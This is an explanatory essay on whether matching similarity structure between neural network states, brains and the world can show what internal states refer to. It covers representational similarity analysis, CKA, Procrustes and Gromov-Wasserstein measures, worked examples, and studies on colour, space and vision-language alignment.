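# Whether similarity structure in neural representations can show what internal states refer to

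## Internal states, structure and reference

A neural network, whether in a brain or a computer, responds to each thing it encounters with a pattern of activity. Its similarity structure is the full set of similarities and differences among these patterns. Neuroscientists and AI researchers measure this structure and compare it with how alike colours look, how far apart places are, or how similar the activity patterns are in another network or brain. The structures often resemble each other to some degree, and some researchers conclude from this that the patterns stand for those colours or places. Whether that follows is a question for the philosophy of mind and language as much as for neuroscience and computer science. Philosophers were already debating a version of it by 1928, before anyone could measure activity patterns in a network.

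### Activity as a point in a space

An artificial network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a numerical value while the network processes an input. The values of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that each unit supplies one axis of a space, so the activity of a layer with n units at a given moment is a single point in n dimensions. For a brain, the numbers come from measurements, such as the signal in each small block of tissue in a scan. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, use "internal state" for any such pattern of activity, whether or not it represents anything.

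Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, illustrate nearness with the words "cat", "kitten" and "truck". Suppose a layer of three units responds to them with the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), (0.8, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The straight-line distance between two vectors is the square root of the summed squares of their differences. It is about 0.14 between "cat" and "kitten" and about 1.15 between "cat" and "truck". Many researchers prefer the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which ignores their length and equals 1 when they point the same way. The cosine is about 0.99 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units.

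The coordinates mean little outside their own network. If engineers train the same program twice on the same data from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" will point in different directions in the two networks. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the position of "cat" relative to everything else stays nearly constant, so a simple transformation such as a rotation aligns one set of vectors with the other. Comparing two networks, or a network and a brain, therefore requires comparing these relations.

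### Structure and isomorphism

The structure of a set of items is the pattern of relations among them, regardless of what the items are. Two very different sets can therefore have the same structure. For example, four seats stand in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and a family consists of Ruth, her daughters Bea and Ana, and Ana's son Tom. If seat 1 is paired with Bea, seat 2 with Ruth, seat 3 with Ana and seat 4 with Tom, then two seats are neighbours exactly when one of the matching people is the other's parent. The seats and the family share this pattern, although sitting next to someone and being someone's parent are otherwise unrelated.

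An isomorphism is a one-to-one assignment f from one set to another such that a and b stand in the relation R if and only if f(a) and f(b) stand in the relation S. If the relations are distances, the distance between a and b must equal the distance between f(a) and f(b), perhaps after a change of scale. Measured data never fit perfectly, so researchers score how close the fit is. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), for instance, does this by correlating one table of distances with another.

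Philosophers call a relation-preserving mapping of this kind a structural correspondence when it connects internal states with things outside the system. A standard example is the "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing corresponds to the layout of the locations.

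The bench also shows that two things can match in structure without one standing for the other. The seats match the family even if four strangers are sitting there and no seat stands for Ruth. They match four stations along a railway line just as well. The pairing with the family also works in reverse, with Tom paired with seat 1 and Bea with seat 4.

### Vehicle, content and reference

A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the distinction with an adding device in which two physical states cause a third. One mapping takes these states to the numerals 2, 3 and 5, and a second takes the numerals to numbers, the third of which is the sum of the first two. The causal interactions are all among the vehicles, and the numbers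 enter only when the states are interpreted. Egan asks what justifies that interpretation.

In brains, even the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that carries its content, can be hard to identify. Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, points out that researchers looking for the physical trace of a memory have proposed molecules, synapses and whole groups of neurons, and that current experiments cannot isolate one candidate from the rest.

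Content, as Martínez (2025) uses the term in *Mental Representation*, includes both complete states of affairs, such as that a cab is approaching, and the contributions of single concepts such as *dog*. Reference is narrower. It is the relation between a word or internal state and the particular thing or kind it is about. For example, the name "Barack Obama" refers to one man, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) discusses what makes the name refer to him. Some philosophers say it is the name's causal history, and others say it is what speakers know or do.

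The content of a thought is distinct from what it refers to. A thought about the Tooth Fairy has content but no referent, as Robins and De Brigard (2024) observe in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*. They also point out that thinking of an animal as having a heart differs in content from thinking of it as having a kidney, even if every animal with one organ has the other. A state can also misrepresent. Someone who mistakes a twig for a snake, for example, is in a state with the false content that a snake is there. Any account of what states are about must allow for such errors.

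### The disputed inference

With these terms the argument that leads from similarity to reference takes three lines.

1. Under some pairing of internal states with the items of a domain, the distances among the states match the distances among the items.
2. The best explanation of such a match is that the states represent that domain.
3. So each state refers to the item that the pairing assigns to it.

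In a typical study from 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing colour words and recorded the activity each prompt produced. They compared the distances among these states with the distances among the colours in CIELAB, a coordinate system for colour. Williams calls the match modest but statistically significant. It could be taken as evidence that the models represent the colours, and that the state produced by "violet" refers to violet, even though the models learned from text alone.

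Williams thinks that the step from a match to representation is "too quick", and offers two other explanations for a match. One is coincidence. Structural correspondences are so common that the distances among a frog's neural states might happen to match those among asteroids in a distant galaxy, and nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids. The other explanation is harder to dismiss and matters more for a system trained on text. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of colour words may themselves mirror the space of colours, and a model that had learned only those statistics would match the colours too. A significance test addresses some kinds of coincidence, but it cannot show whether the model's states represent colours or text with the same pattern.

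In the colour study, the experimenters paired internal states with colours themselves, using their knowledge of which word was in each prompt and which colour that word names in English. The distances showed only that this pairing fitted.

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tries to do without such help. Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled the ten output neurons of each test network, and tested whether the relations between those neurons were enough to identify which neuron stood for which digit. The relations were cosines between the neurons' incoming connection weights, so the vehicles here are single neurons, not patterns of activity. Lässig searched all 3,628,800 possible orderings for the one that best fitted a reference table. For networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training,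 the best ordering was correct every time. For networks with standard training, accuracy was 38%, compared with 10% for guessing. Lässig concludes that in the dropout networks relational structure alone "completely determines what each neuron represents".

The result is striking, and it depends on the number of neurons. With only two, the method did no better than chance, for the same reason that the bench can be read from either end. Accuracy relative to chance rose with each neuron that Lässig added. But the reference table was an average over five other networks whose neurons Lässig had already matched to digits. The search found which neuron in a new network corresponds to the "seven" neuron in the old ones, and Lässig already knew from the training labels that the old neuron was associated with sevens. Similarity structure made it possible to transfer labels very reliably from one network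 to another, but the labels themselves came from training.

### Four conclusions of rising strength

Much of the disagreement about studies like these comes from conflating claims that need different evidence. The colour case again helps distinguish them.

| Conclusion | In the colour case | What it takes to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems share a geometry | Distances among the model's states resemble distances among colours | A comparison of two sets of distances |
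| The states carry readable information about a domain | A simple decoder recovers a colour's coordinates from the state | A decoder that succeeds on new items |
| The states represent the domain | The states are about colours, and not merely about colour words | An account of what makes a state a representation, and of one domain rather than another |
| This state refers to this item | The state that "violet" produces is about violet | An account of reference |

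Two representations can share a geometry even when they have no referent. Ramidi and Scharp note that "dragon" has nearly the same place among English words as its counterpart has among Portuguese words, close to the words for serpents and monsters. The two states match even though dragons do not exist. Agreement between two systems therefore does not by itself establish reference. The example does not refute the three-line argument, which starts from a match with items that exist.

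A neural response can also carry information about a feature without representing it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, in which all the red apples happen to be ripe and all the green ones unripe. A neural response that tracks colour will then carry information about ripeness, and an experimenter who never considered colour will take it for a representation of ripeness. Using a variety that can be green and ripe at once would show which of the two features the response tracks. Pohl and colleagues also ask for evidence that the brain uses the response in later processing.

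Baker and colleagues add that information alone does not determine what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex may carry information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface at the same time. Information also does not account for error. Someone who has just put on glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup on the right. Their visual system carries as much information about the cup as anyone else's, but it represents the cup in the wrong place.

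A structure can represent a domain without determining which item each of its parts refers to. Suppose Ruth's family does use the bench as a model of itself. The seats then represent the family, but the pattern of neighbours still leaves open whether seat 1 stands for Bea or Tom. Martínez draws a related distinction between what makes something a representation and what its content is. Evidence that place cells help a rat find its way bears on both questions, but to say that one cell stands for one corner of the maze, we also need something that ties the cell to that corner.

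The two weaker conclusions require only measurement and statistics, not an account of reference, so they remain valuable whatever philosophers decide. The claim that states represent a domain requires a theory of representation that can explain why they represent colours rather than colour words. Only the claim in line 3 of the argument, that a particular state refers to a particular item, requires a full account of reference.

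### Labels on internal states

The distinction matters in practice for interpretability, the attempt to explain what AI systems do in terms that people can understand. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that people in AI often call any internal pattern of activity a representation. He reserves the word for patterns that stand for something, such as Paris, cats, or happiness. A researcher who labels a pattern "Paris" is claiming that it stands for Paris, and people who later rely on the label may never see the evidence for it. If that evidence was a match of distances, the label could fail as "ripeness" fails for green apples. It would fit every case in the original test but mislead its users as soon as two features that used to occur together no longer did.

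On Egan's view, there is no single correct label to find, because content is a gloss that theorists put on a mechanism to suit what they want to explain. The same state in a frog may count as representing a fly when they are explaining how the frog fits into its environment, and a small dark moving thing when they are explaining how its eyes work. Egan still requires that the state track what the label names and that the system use the state in the capacity under study, so even on this relaxed view, matching distances would not be enough to justify a label.

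Chalmers argues that safety researchers need to know a system's goals and its model of the world, and that even correct labels for individual concepts are not enough to show these. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

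## How representational similarity measures work

By 1970, psychologists had thought of comparing the relations among states rather than the states themselves, long before anyone applied the idea to brain scans or language models.

### Second-order isomorphism

An account of representation that goes back to Aristotle relies on resemblance, so the representation of a tomato has something of the tomato's redness and roundness. No one now thinks that a brain state is red or round. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed instead that the relations among representations match the relations among the things represented, which they called second-order isomorphism. In their example, repeated in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026), the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation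 of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

Shepard and Chipman tested the idea on the shapes of 15 US states. People judged how alike the shapes were, first from the names alone and then from outlines, and the two sets of judgements agreed closely. The remembered shapes of Colorado and Oregon, whatever form they take in the brain, are about as similar to each other as the outlines on paper are. Shepard and Chipman knew from the names which remembered shape to compare with which outline.

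In 1998, the computer scientist Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this idea. He asked what makes the internal state of someone looking at a cat refer to the cat's shape, and answered that vision represents the similarities between shapes without needing to rebuild each shape inside the head. In his model, each of several detectors responds most strongly to one familiar shape, such as a cow or a car, and more weakly the more a shape differs from it. Together, the responses locate a new shape by its similarity to the familiar ones, much as bearings on several landmarks locate a walker on a map. A few detectors can therefore represent many shapes that have no detector of their own.

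Edelman also distinguished degrees of fidelity. At the least, different shapes must produce different responses. A more faithful representation keeps each shape's nearest neighbour, so that the response to a cow is closest to the response to the shape most like a cow. The most faithful representation keeps the rank order of all the distances between shapes. A mapping that does this for every point in a space can only shift, rotate, reflect or rescale that space.

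In Edelman's theory, shapes cause the responses through the light that reaches the eye. Causation therefore determines which response goes with which shape, and similarity accounts for how faithfully the set of responses represents the set of shapes.

*The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a reply to Edelman from the same year, argues that without a clear definition of similarity among things in the world, his mapping between the world and a description of it is really a mapping between two descriptions. The objection matters for any study that starts from a table of distances among things. For example, red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet they look more alike than either does to green. A researcher comparing internal states with colours must choose whether to measure distance by wavelength or appearance, and a match holds only relative to that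 choice.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, brought the idea into neuroscience to solve a practical problem. To test a computer model against a brain, researchers had to match each unit of the model to a recorded neuron or block of tissue, and they rarely had a principled way to do so. Comparing tables of distances removes the need to match units, though the model and the person must still see the same pictures. If both see the same 50 pictures, each yields a table with 50 rows and 50 columns, however many units the model has and however many blocks of tissue the scanner records. Kriegeskorte and his co-authors called such a table a representational dissimilarity matrix.

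Despite the word "representational" in these names, researchers can compute a dissimilarity matrix from any set of activity patterns, whether or not the patterns stand for anything. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that researchers should not equate the geometry of a system's states with its representation of the world. They point out that most psychologists and neuroscientists understand representation as a relation between cognitive states and things outside the system.

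### RSA step by step

An RSA study begins with a choice of items, such as pictures, words or places, and this choice limits what the study can show. If every red apple in the set is ripe, as in the example from Pohl and colleagues, no later step can separate colour from ripeness.

The experimenter then presents each item and records the resulting state. In a brain scan, this is usually an average over repeated presentations. In a language model, the experimenter must choose a layer and prompts that bring out the concept. Cowley and colleagues, for example, build each concept's vector from 72 prompts. They average the activity in contexts that express the concept and subtract the average in contexts that do not. This removes much of what the contexts have in common, such as their style.

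The next step is the dissimilarity matrix, a table of the distances between every pair of states. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and every state is at distance zero from itself, so with n items only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal are informative. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the matrix shows which distinctions between items a representation emphasises and which it plays down. It can also show what other parts of a system could read from the states. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full matrix captures the information available to any linear readout, meaning any weighted sum of the units, if researchers first transform the data so that noise is equal in all directions.

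Researchers can choose from several distances, each with its own pitfalls. The simplest is straight-line distance, but many studies use 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across units. This measure can mislead when two items evoke hardly any response. Their patterns are then mostly noise, so the correlation is close to zero and the distance is near 1, even though no decoder could tell the items apart.

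Noise also inflates straight-line distances, because random errors tend to push two measured patterns apart even if the true patterns are identical. Researchers usually correct for this by measuring each pattern twice and computing the difference between the two patterns separately in each half of the data. They then multiply the two differences unit by unit and add up the products. Errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. Some of the resulting distance estimates are negative, and researchers keep them because dropping them would bring the bias back.

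The experimenter lists the entries above the diagonal of each system's matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists. Pearson's correlation measures how close the lists come to a straight-line relation, while Spearman's uses only the rank of each entry. To test the result against chance, the experimenter shuffles the labels of one matrix many times, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how often it is at least as high as the original.

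### Four states and four towns

Suppose a layer has a single unit, so that its states are points on a line. Four of them, A, B, C and D, lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Four towns, K, L, M and N, lie along a road at kilometres 0, 10, 30 and 70. An experimenter shows the network a photograph of K and records state A, then L and records B, M and records C, and N and records D. The distances among the states are:

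| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The distances among the towns, in kilometres, are:

| | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| **L** | 10 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| **M** | 30 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| **N** | 70 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Reading the entries above the diagonal row by row gives 1, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4 for the states and 10, 30, 70, 20, 60, 40 for the towns. Both lists have the ranks 1, 3, 6, 2, 5, 4. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

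ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of entries and δ is the difference between the two ranks of an entry. Here every δ is zero, so ρ = 1.0.

If the experimenter reverses the pairing, A goes with N, B with M, C with L and D with K, while the states and the towns stay where they were. The distance between A and B is now compared with the 40 kilometres between N and M. The list of town distances becomes 40, 60, 70, 20, 30, 10, with ranks 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 1. Ignoring signs, the rank differences are 3, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 3. Their squares add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(6 × 35) = 0.26.

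Four items allow 24 pairings, few enough to check them all. Their correlations average zero and range from −0.66 to 1.0, and only the original pairing reaches 1.0. The shuffling test therefore gives p = 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest value possible with four items. The reversed pairing's score of 0.26 is unremarkable, because seven of the 24 pairings score at least that high. Swapping just K and L still gives 0.89, which would look like a success in a study even though half of the labels were wrong.

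Cowley and colleagues faced the same limit on p. They tested whether a language model arranges its states for water words, such as "snow" and "boiling water", the way it arranges its states for temperatures. Six words allow only 720 pairings, so p cannot fall below about 0.0014. They therefore pooled 18 words and drew 5,000 random shuffles.

Their study also shows why the chance level has to be calculated by shuffling the labels rather than taken from a textbook table. They compared "moves", the differences between pairs of states, such as the step from icy water to boiling water. Two moves that share an endpoint resemble each other however the labels are assigned, and this alone raised the average correlation for shuffled labels to about 0.31 in one layer. The correct labels scored 0.62 in that layer, which is well above chance, but the margin is smaller than it would be against a baseline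 of zero.

A shuffling test compares the researchers' pairing with typical pairings, so it gives little information about the best alternatives. Eighteen words have about 6.4 quadrillion orderings. Even if only one ordering in 10,000 beat theirs, about 640 billion would be better, and a sample of 5,000 would probably miss them all.

### CKA, Procrustes and Gromov-Wasserstein

Other measures start from the states themselves. Let X be a table of one system's states, with one row per item and one column per unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the other system, with the items in the same order. The researcher subtracts each column's average from its entries, so that both sets of states centre on zero. In the formulas, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

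Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator is large when units in one system rise and fall with units in the other across the items. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA is closely related to RSA. Squaring all the distances in each matrix, adjusting both matrices so that every row and column averages zero, and taking the cosine between the results also gives linear CKA. With one unit in each system, as in the example, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions of the states and the positions of the towns.

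Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of states remain after the best possible rotation or reflection:

Procrustes(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. If one system has fewer units, the researcher fills in columns of zeros, and most researchers first divide each table by its own ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖ to remove differences of scale. Edelman and his colleague Cutzu used a Procrustes distance in an experiment with animal-like shapes drawn by computer. They worked out from people's errors and response times how alike the shapes seemed, and compared the resulting layout with the one they had built into the shapes. The distance was 0.66, against an average of 3.14 when they shuffled the points (they used a different scale from the one here).

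Gromov-Wasserstein distance goes back to the dissimilarity matrices. Write dᵢₖ for the distance between states i and k, and eⱼₗ for the distance between towns j and l. Then

GW(d, e) = min over T of Σ (dᵢₖ − eⱼₗ)² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. T is a table of weights, none of them negative, that says how much of state i goes with town j. Each row and each column of T adds up to 1/n. If every row has a single non-zero entry, T is an ordinary one-to-one pairing; otherwise it splits some items among several partners. For each candidate T, the formula adds up the mismatches between distances that T puts together. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is the smallest total, and the T that achieves it is the best pairing. For large sets nobody can try every T. Algorithms start from a guess and improve it step by step, and they sometimes stop at a pairing that is not the best one.

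Shifting, rotating or reflecting one system's states leaves all these scores unchanged, though for RSA this is fully true only with straight-line distances. With 1 − r, a rotation can change the score because it can change a pattern's average across units, which r subtracts. The measures differ in which other changes affect their scores, as the last two columns of the table show. One column reverses the pairing, and the other keeps the original pairing but moves town N from kilometre 70 to kilometre 1,000.

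| Measure | What it ignores besides rotation | Perfect score | Pairing reversed | N at km 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Spearman | Scale; any distortion that keeps distances in the same order | 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Pearson | Scale | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Linear CKA | Scale | 1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes | Scale, after division by ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | The labelling of items; scale, after division of each matrix by its largest entry | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

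Moving N by 930 kilometres leaves Spearman's correlation at exactly 1 because the six distances keep their order. A change that stretches or squeezes distances without reordering them is called a monotone distortion. Whether a measure should ignore it depends on what the researcher thinks the distances mean. Cowley and colleagues chose ranks because earlier work had found that, for concepts far apart in a language model, the order of the distances still tracks difference in meaning but their size no longer does. Ranks would not suit a researcher asking whether a rat's brain contains a map to scale, because they discard the relative sizes of the distances.

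The reversed pairing scores 0.26 on RSA but 0.71 on CKA. Under that pairing, the positions of the towns fall as those of the states rise, with a correlation of −0.84. CKA squares this correlation, which removes the minus sign. RSA gives a lower score because it compares individual distances, and this pairing matches a distance of 1 with 40 and a distance of 4 with 10. A statement that two structures are "71% similar" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

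### Who supplies the pairing

The bottom row of the table differs from the others in where the pairing comes from. In RSA, CKA and Procrustes analysis, the experimenter supplies it. The network produced state A when the experimenter showed it a photograph of town K, so A and K each go in the first row of their own table. The comparison that follows is structural, but the experimenter had already linked A to K through the labels before computing any distances. The colour study by Abdou and colleagues worked the same way.

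Cowley and colleagues state explicitly that computing every pairing of moves would have taken too much computation, so they chose the one they would expect from a model that understands the world well, in which "boiling water" goes with 100 °C. Both sets of states come from inside the model, and the study doesn't measure any real water. The researchers connect the two sets using their own knowledge of English and physics.

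A high RSA score shows that an assignment of states to towns, made on grounds other than structure, preserves the relations. It cannot show that structure determined which state refers to which town, because the researcher had to make the assignment before computing the score. The result is still useful. In the example, someone who has learned from the photographs that A goes with K and B with L can use the spacing of the states to predict how far M is from N.

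Gromov-Wasserstein methods need no such assignment. The researcher can delete the names from both matrices, shuffle the rows, and run the algorithm without using any record of which photograph produced which state. In the example, the best T pairs A with K, B with L, C with M and D with N, with a mismatch of zero. With both matrices scaled as in the table, swapping K and L gives a mismatch of 0.01, and the full reversal gives 0.09. The search works because the six distances among the states are all different. If the towns and the states had been evenly spaced, the reversed pairing would have fitted just as well because of the symmetry. The method is structure-only in the strict sense because it uses only relations within each set, and finding a pairing this way is called blind alignment.

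Whether a method is blind depends less on its formula than on whether a researcher fixes the order of the rows in advance. A researcher can make RSA blind by computing Spearman's correlation for all 24 pairings and keeping the highest, which recovers the right pairing here. Ordinary RSA, as Dujmović and colleagues describe it, involves no such search because it correlates distances between corresponding activations. Conversely, a researcher who fixes T in advance reduces the Gromov-Wasserstein formula to a sum of squared differences between two labelled matrices.

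A blind study can still use labels to count how many pairs the search matched correctly, as long as the search itself runs without them. If even a few known pairs guide the search, the result no longer depends on structure alone. When an arrangement is nearly symmetrical, those pairs could determine which of two similar matchings the search selects.

Even a fully blind search compares two sets that somebody selected. The experimenter chose to give the algorithm the distances among four towns. If it had received the gaps between the years 1900, 1910, 1930 and 1970 instead, it would have paired A with 1900 and D with 1970, also with zero mismatch.

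## What similarity studies of learned representations have found

Claims that language models represent colours, places or objects rest on a small number of experiments. In most of them, the researchers chose how to pair the items and then tested whether the pairing preserved the relations among them. The results differ in how closely the relations agree and in what the researchers compared the internal states with, which was sometimes a measured property of things in the world and sometimes only another set of internal states.

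### Colour words and colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* whether a model trained only on text arranges colour words the way people see colours. They started from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For each of the 18 most common colour names, the researchers averaged the positions of the chips that people had given that name.

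The internal state for each colour name was the average of the states a model produced for 366 short sentences containing that name, such as "the skirt is red". Every colour appeared in the same sentences, so differences between the averages come from the colour word.

They then compared the two dissimilarity matrices using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. τ is the share of pairs of entries ranked in the same order in both matrices, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. In the best layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, τ was 0.24, which means that about 62% of pairs were in the same order and about 38% were in opposite orders. The table also gives results for ELECTRA, a similar model, and for simpler word vectors.

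| Source of the vectors | RSA (Kendall's τ) | Linear map to CIELAB |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of neighbouring words, one word either side | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Counts of neighbouring words, three words either side | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that a model can learn an approximation of perceptual colour space from text, and that large language models encode it markedly better than word counts do. Their RSA scores support the first claim more firmly than the second, since BERT's lead over fastText is only 0.01. The scores are evidence of a coarse shared geometry, because the agreement comes mostly from broad groups of colours. Violet lies close to purple, lavender and pink in both matrices and far from black and olive, but the order of distances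 within such groups does not match consistently.

### Probes for places and dates

The last column of the table comes from a different method, probing. A probe is a small decoder, usually a weighted sum of the units. A researcher trains it to predict a known property of each item from the item's state, then tests it on new items. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recorded the states that language models produced for the names of places, and of people, works and events with known dates. Linear probes predicted the coordinates or date from these states, including for names not used to train the probes.

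A probe can recover a property that a similarity measure fails to detect. In the earlier example of four towns at kilometres 0, 10, 30 and 70, suppose that each state now has two units. One takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 7, as before. The other takes 0, 50, 10 and 40, perhaps because it responds to how often each name appears in print. A probe that multiplies the first unit by ten and ignores the second gives every position exactly. However, the distances among the states depend almost entirely on the second unit, and their Spearman correlation with the distances among the towns is −0.26. The results differ because RSA includes everything that makes two states differ, while a probe is fitted to find the few directions that carry one property.

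Success with a probe therefore shows that the states carry readable information about places and dates, but not that the model uses it. The probe's predictions also depend partly on the labels used to train it. If a researcher trained the same probe on a map with east and west exchanged, it would predict the reversed positions just as accurately, because only the signs of some weights would need to change.

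In the colour study, the labels contributed more than the scores suggest. The probe's input for each chip was an average of the states for colour words, weighted by how many people had used each word for that chip. If 40 people called a chip green and 11 called it blue, its state lay about four-fifths of the way from "blue" to "green". The probe only had to learn one position in colour space for each of 18 words, and people's votes then determined where each chip fell between them. Eighteen arbitrary vectors would also have allowed this, as long as none was a weighted sum of the others. That probably explains why word counts alone reach 0.72. As a control, Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours among the chips and subtracted the resulting score, but shuffling also breaks the link between the votes and the colours. Replacing the word vectors with random ones would have better tested what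 the language model contributes.

### Language models and vision models

Unlike colours and places, objects such as lemons and bicycles don't come with coordinates, so researchers often use a vision model's states in place of a measured property. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared 14 vision models with 14 language models in this way. They averaged a vision model's states over many photographs of each concept, and a language model's states over Wikipedia sentences containing the matching word. They used 70% of the concepts to compute the rotation that best maps the visual states onto the language states, then applied it to the other 30% and looked up which words lay nearest to each result.

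For the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates for 64.1% of the held-out concepts. Guessing would give 0.15%. Rotating onto a space that records only each word's length and frequency gave 0.61%, and shuffling the words in the language model reduced the rate to 0.11%. Success rates were higher for larger language models. They were also higher for words with a single meaning (57%) than for words with four or more (25%).

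Li and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model learned from independent data, so any similarity must arise because both model the world. The best vision model learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, so language might have influenced what it learned. But models that learned only to fill in missing patches of photographs still reached about 55%, so category labels cannot account for most of the effect.

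The match is less precise than 64% suggests. The exact word was nearest for only about one concept in 20. Li and colleagues estimate that the nearest 100 words correspond roughly to a coarse class of meanings. A photograph of a lemon is usually near the right sort of words, but often closer to another word than to "lemon".

Li and colleagues were responding to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined a system that has learned from text and also has many photographs, but nothing connecting the two. Bender and Koller argued that such a system could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Li and colleagues reply that this argument fails if researchers can align language and vision models with little or no supervision. They also claim that "some level of referential semantics" emerges from training on text alone.

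Their experiments only partly meet that condition. A rotation learned from as few as 297 labelled pairs did far better than chance on other concepts, but every algorithm they tried without labelled pairs failed. Some of these algorithms recovered the right alignment when they started close to it, so a better search might succeed, and alignment without labelled pairs has since worked on some small sets of concepts. In the experiments that succeeded, people had connected several hundred words to photographs, and the shared geometry extended those connections to further words. This is a substantial finding about structure, but it relied on words whose reference was already settled.

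Søgaard (2025), in *Language acquisition in vector space*, has since applied the same similarity to the dispute over how much of language is innate. He suggests that much linguistic structure can come from data outside language.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that neural networks with different designs, goals and training data are converging on one representation. They describe it as a statistical model of reality, meaning the joint probabilities of the events in the world that produce our data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and on this hypothesis larger models recover more of that world.

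Their measure counts shared neighbours. Give n items to two models, A and B. For each item i, let N_A(i) be the k items whose states lie nearest to it in A, and N_B(i) the k nearest in B. The score is

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where the sum runs over all items. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models. Huh and colleagues set k to 10. To compare a language model with a vision model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, and counted a picture and its own caption as one item. The pairing again came from people.

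Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks tended to give an image similar nearest neighbours, while weak models differed both from the strong ones and from each other. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that both results arise because fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. They concede that models that learn through different senses may never agree completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

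These results establish only that models increasingly share a geometry with each other. The reality they all represent could explain the agreement, but so could overlap in their training data, or the fact that people usually write a caption while looking at the picture. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have reached no consensus on what "Platonic object" models are supposed to converge to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what fixes the content of a state, perhaps one based on the tasks that the state serves. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation.

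The convergence hypothesis also requires stronger agreement than shared neighbours can establish. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges criteria of agreement in a lattice, a partial order from weaker to stronger. Convergence as the hypothesis describes it is at the top, and shared neighbours are near the bottom. For example, two maps of a country could show the same nearest town for every town and still differ on every distance.

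### Chance baselines and larger samples

Two studies from 2026 tested how much of the convergence remains under better controls. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined how high scores can be by chance. Some measures, including CKA, give unrelated states a positive score that grows with the number of units per item. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper models more chances of a high one. Stronger language models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if they had nothing more in common with vision models.

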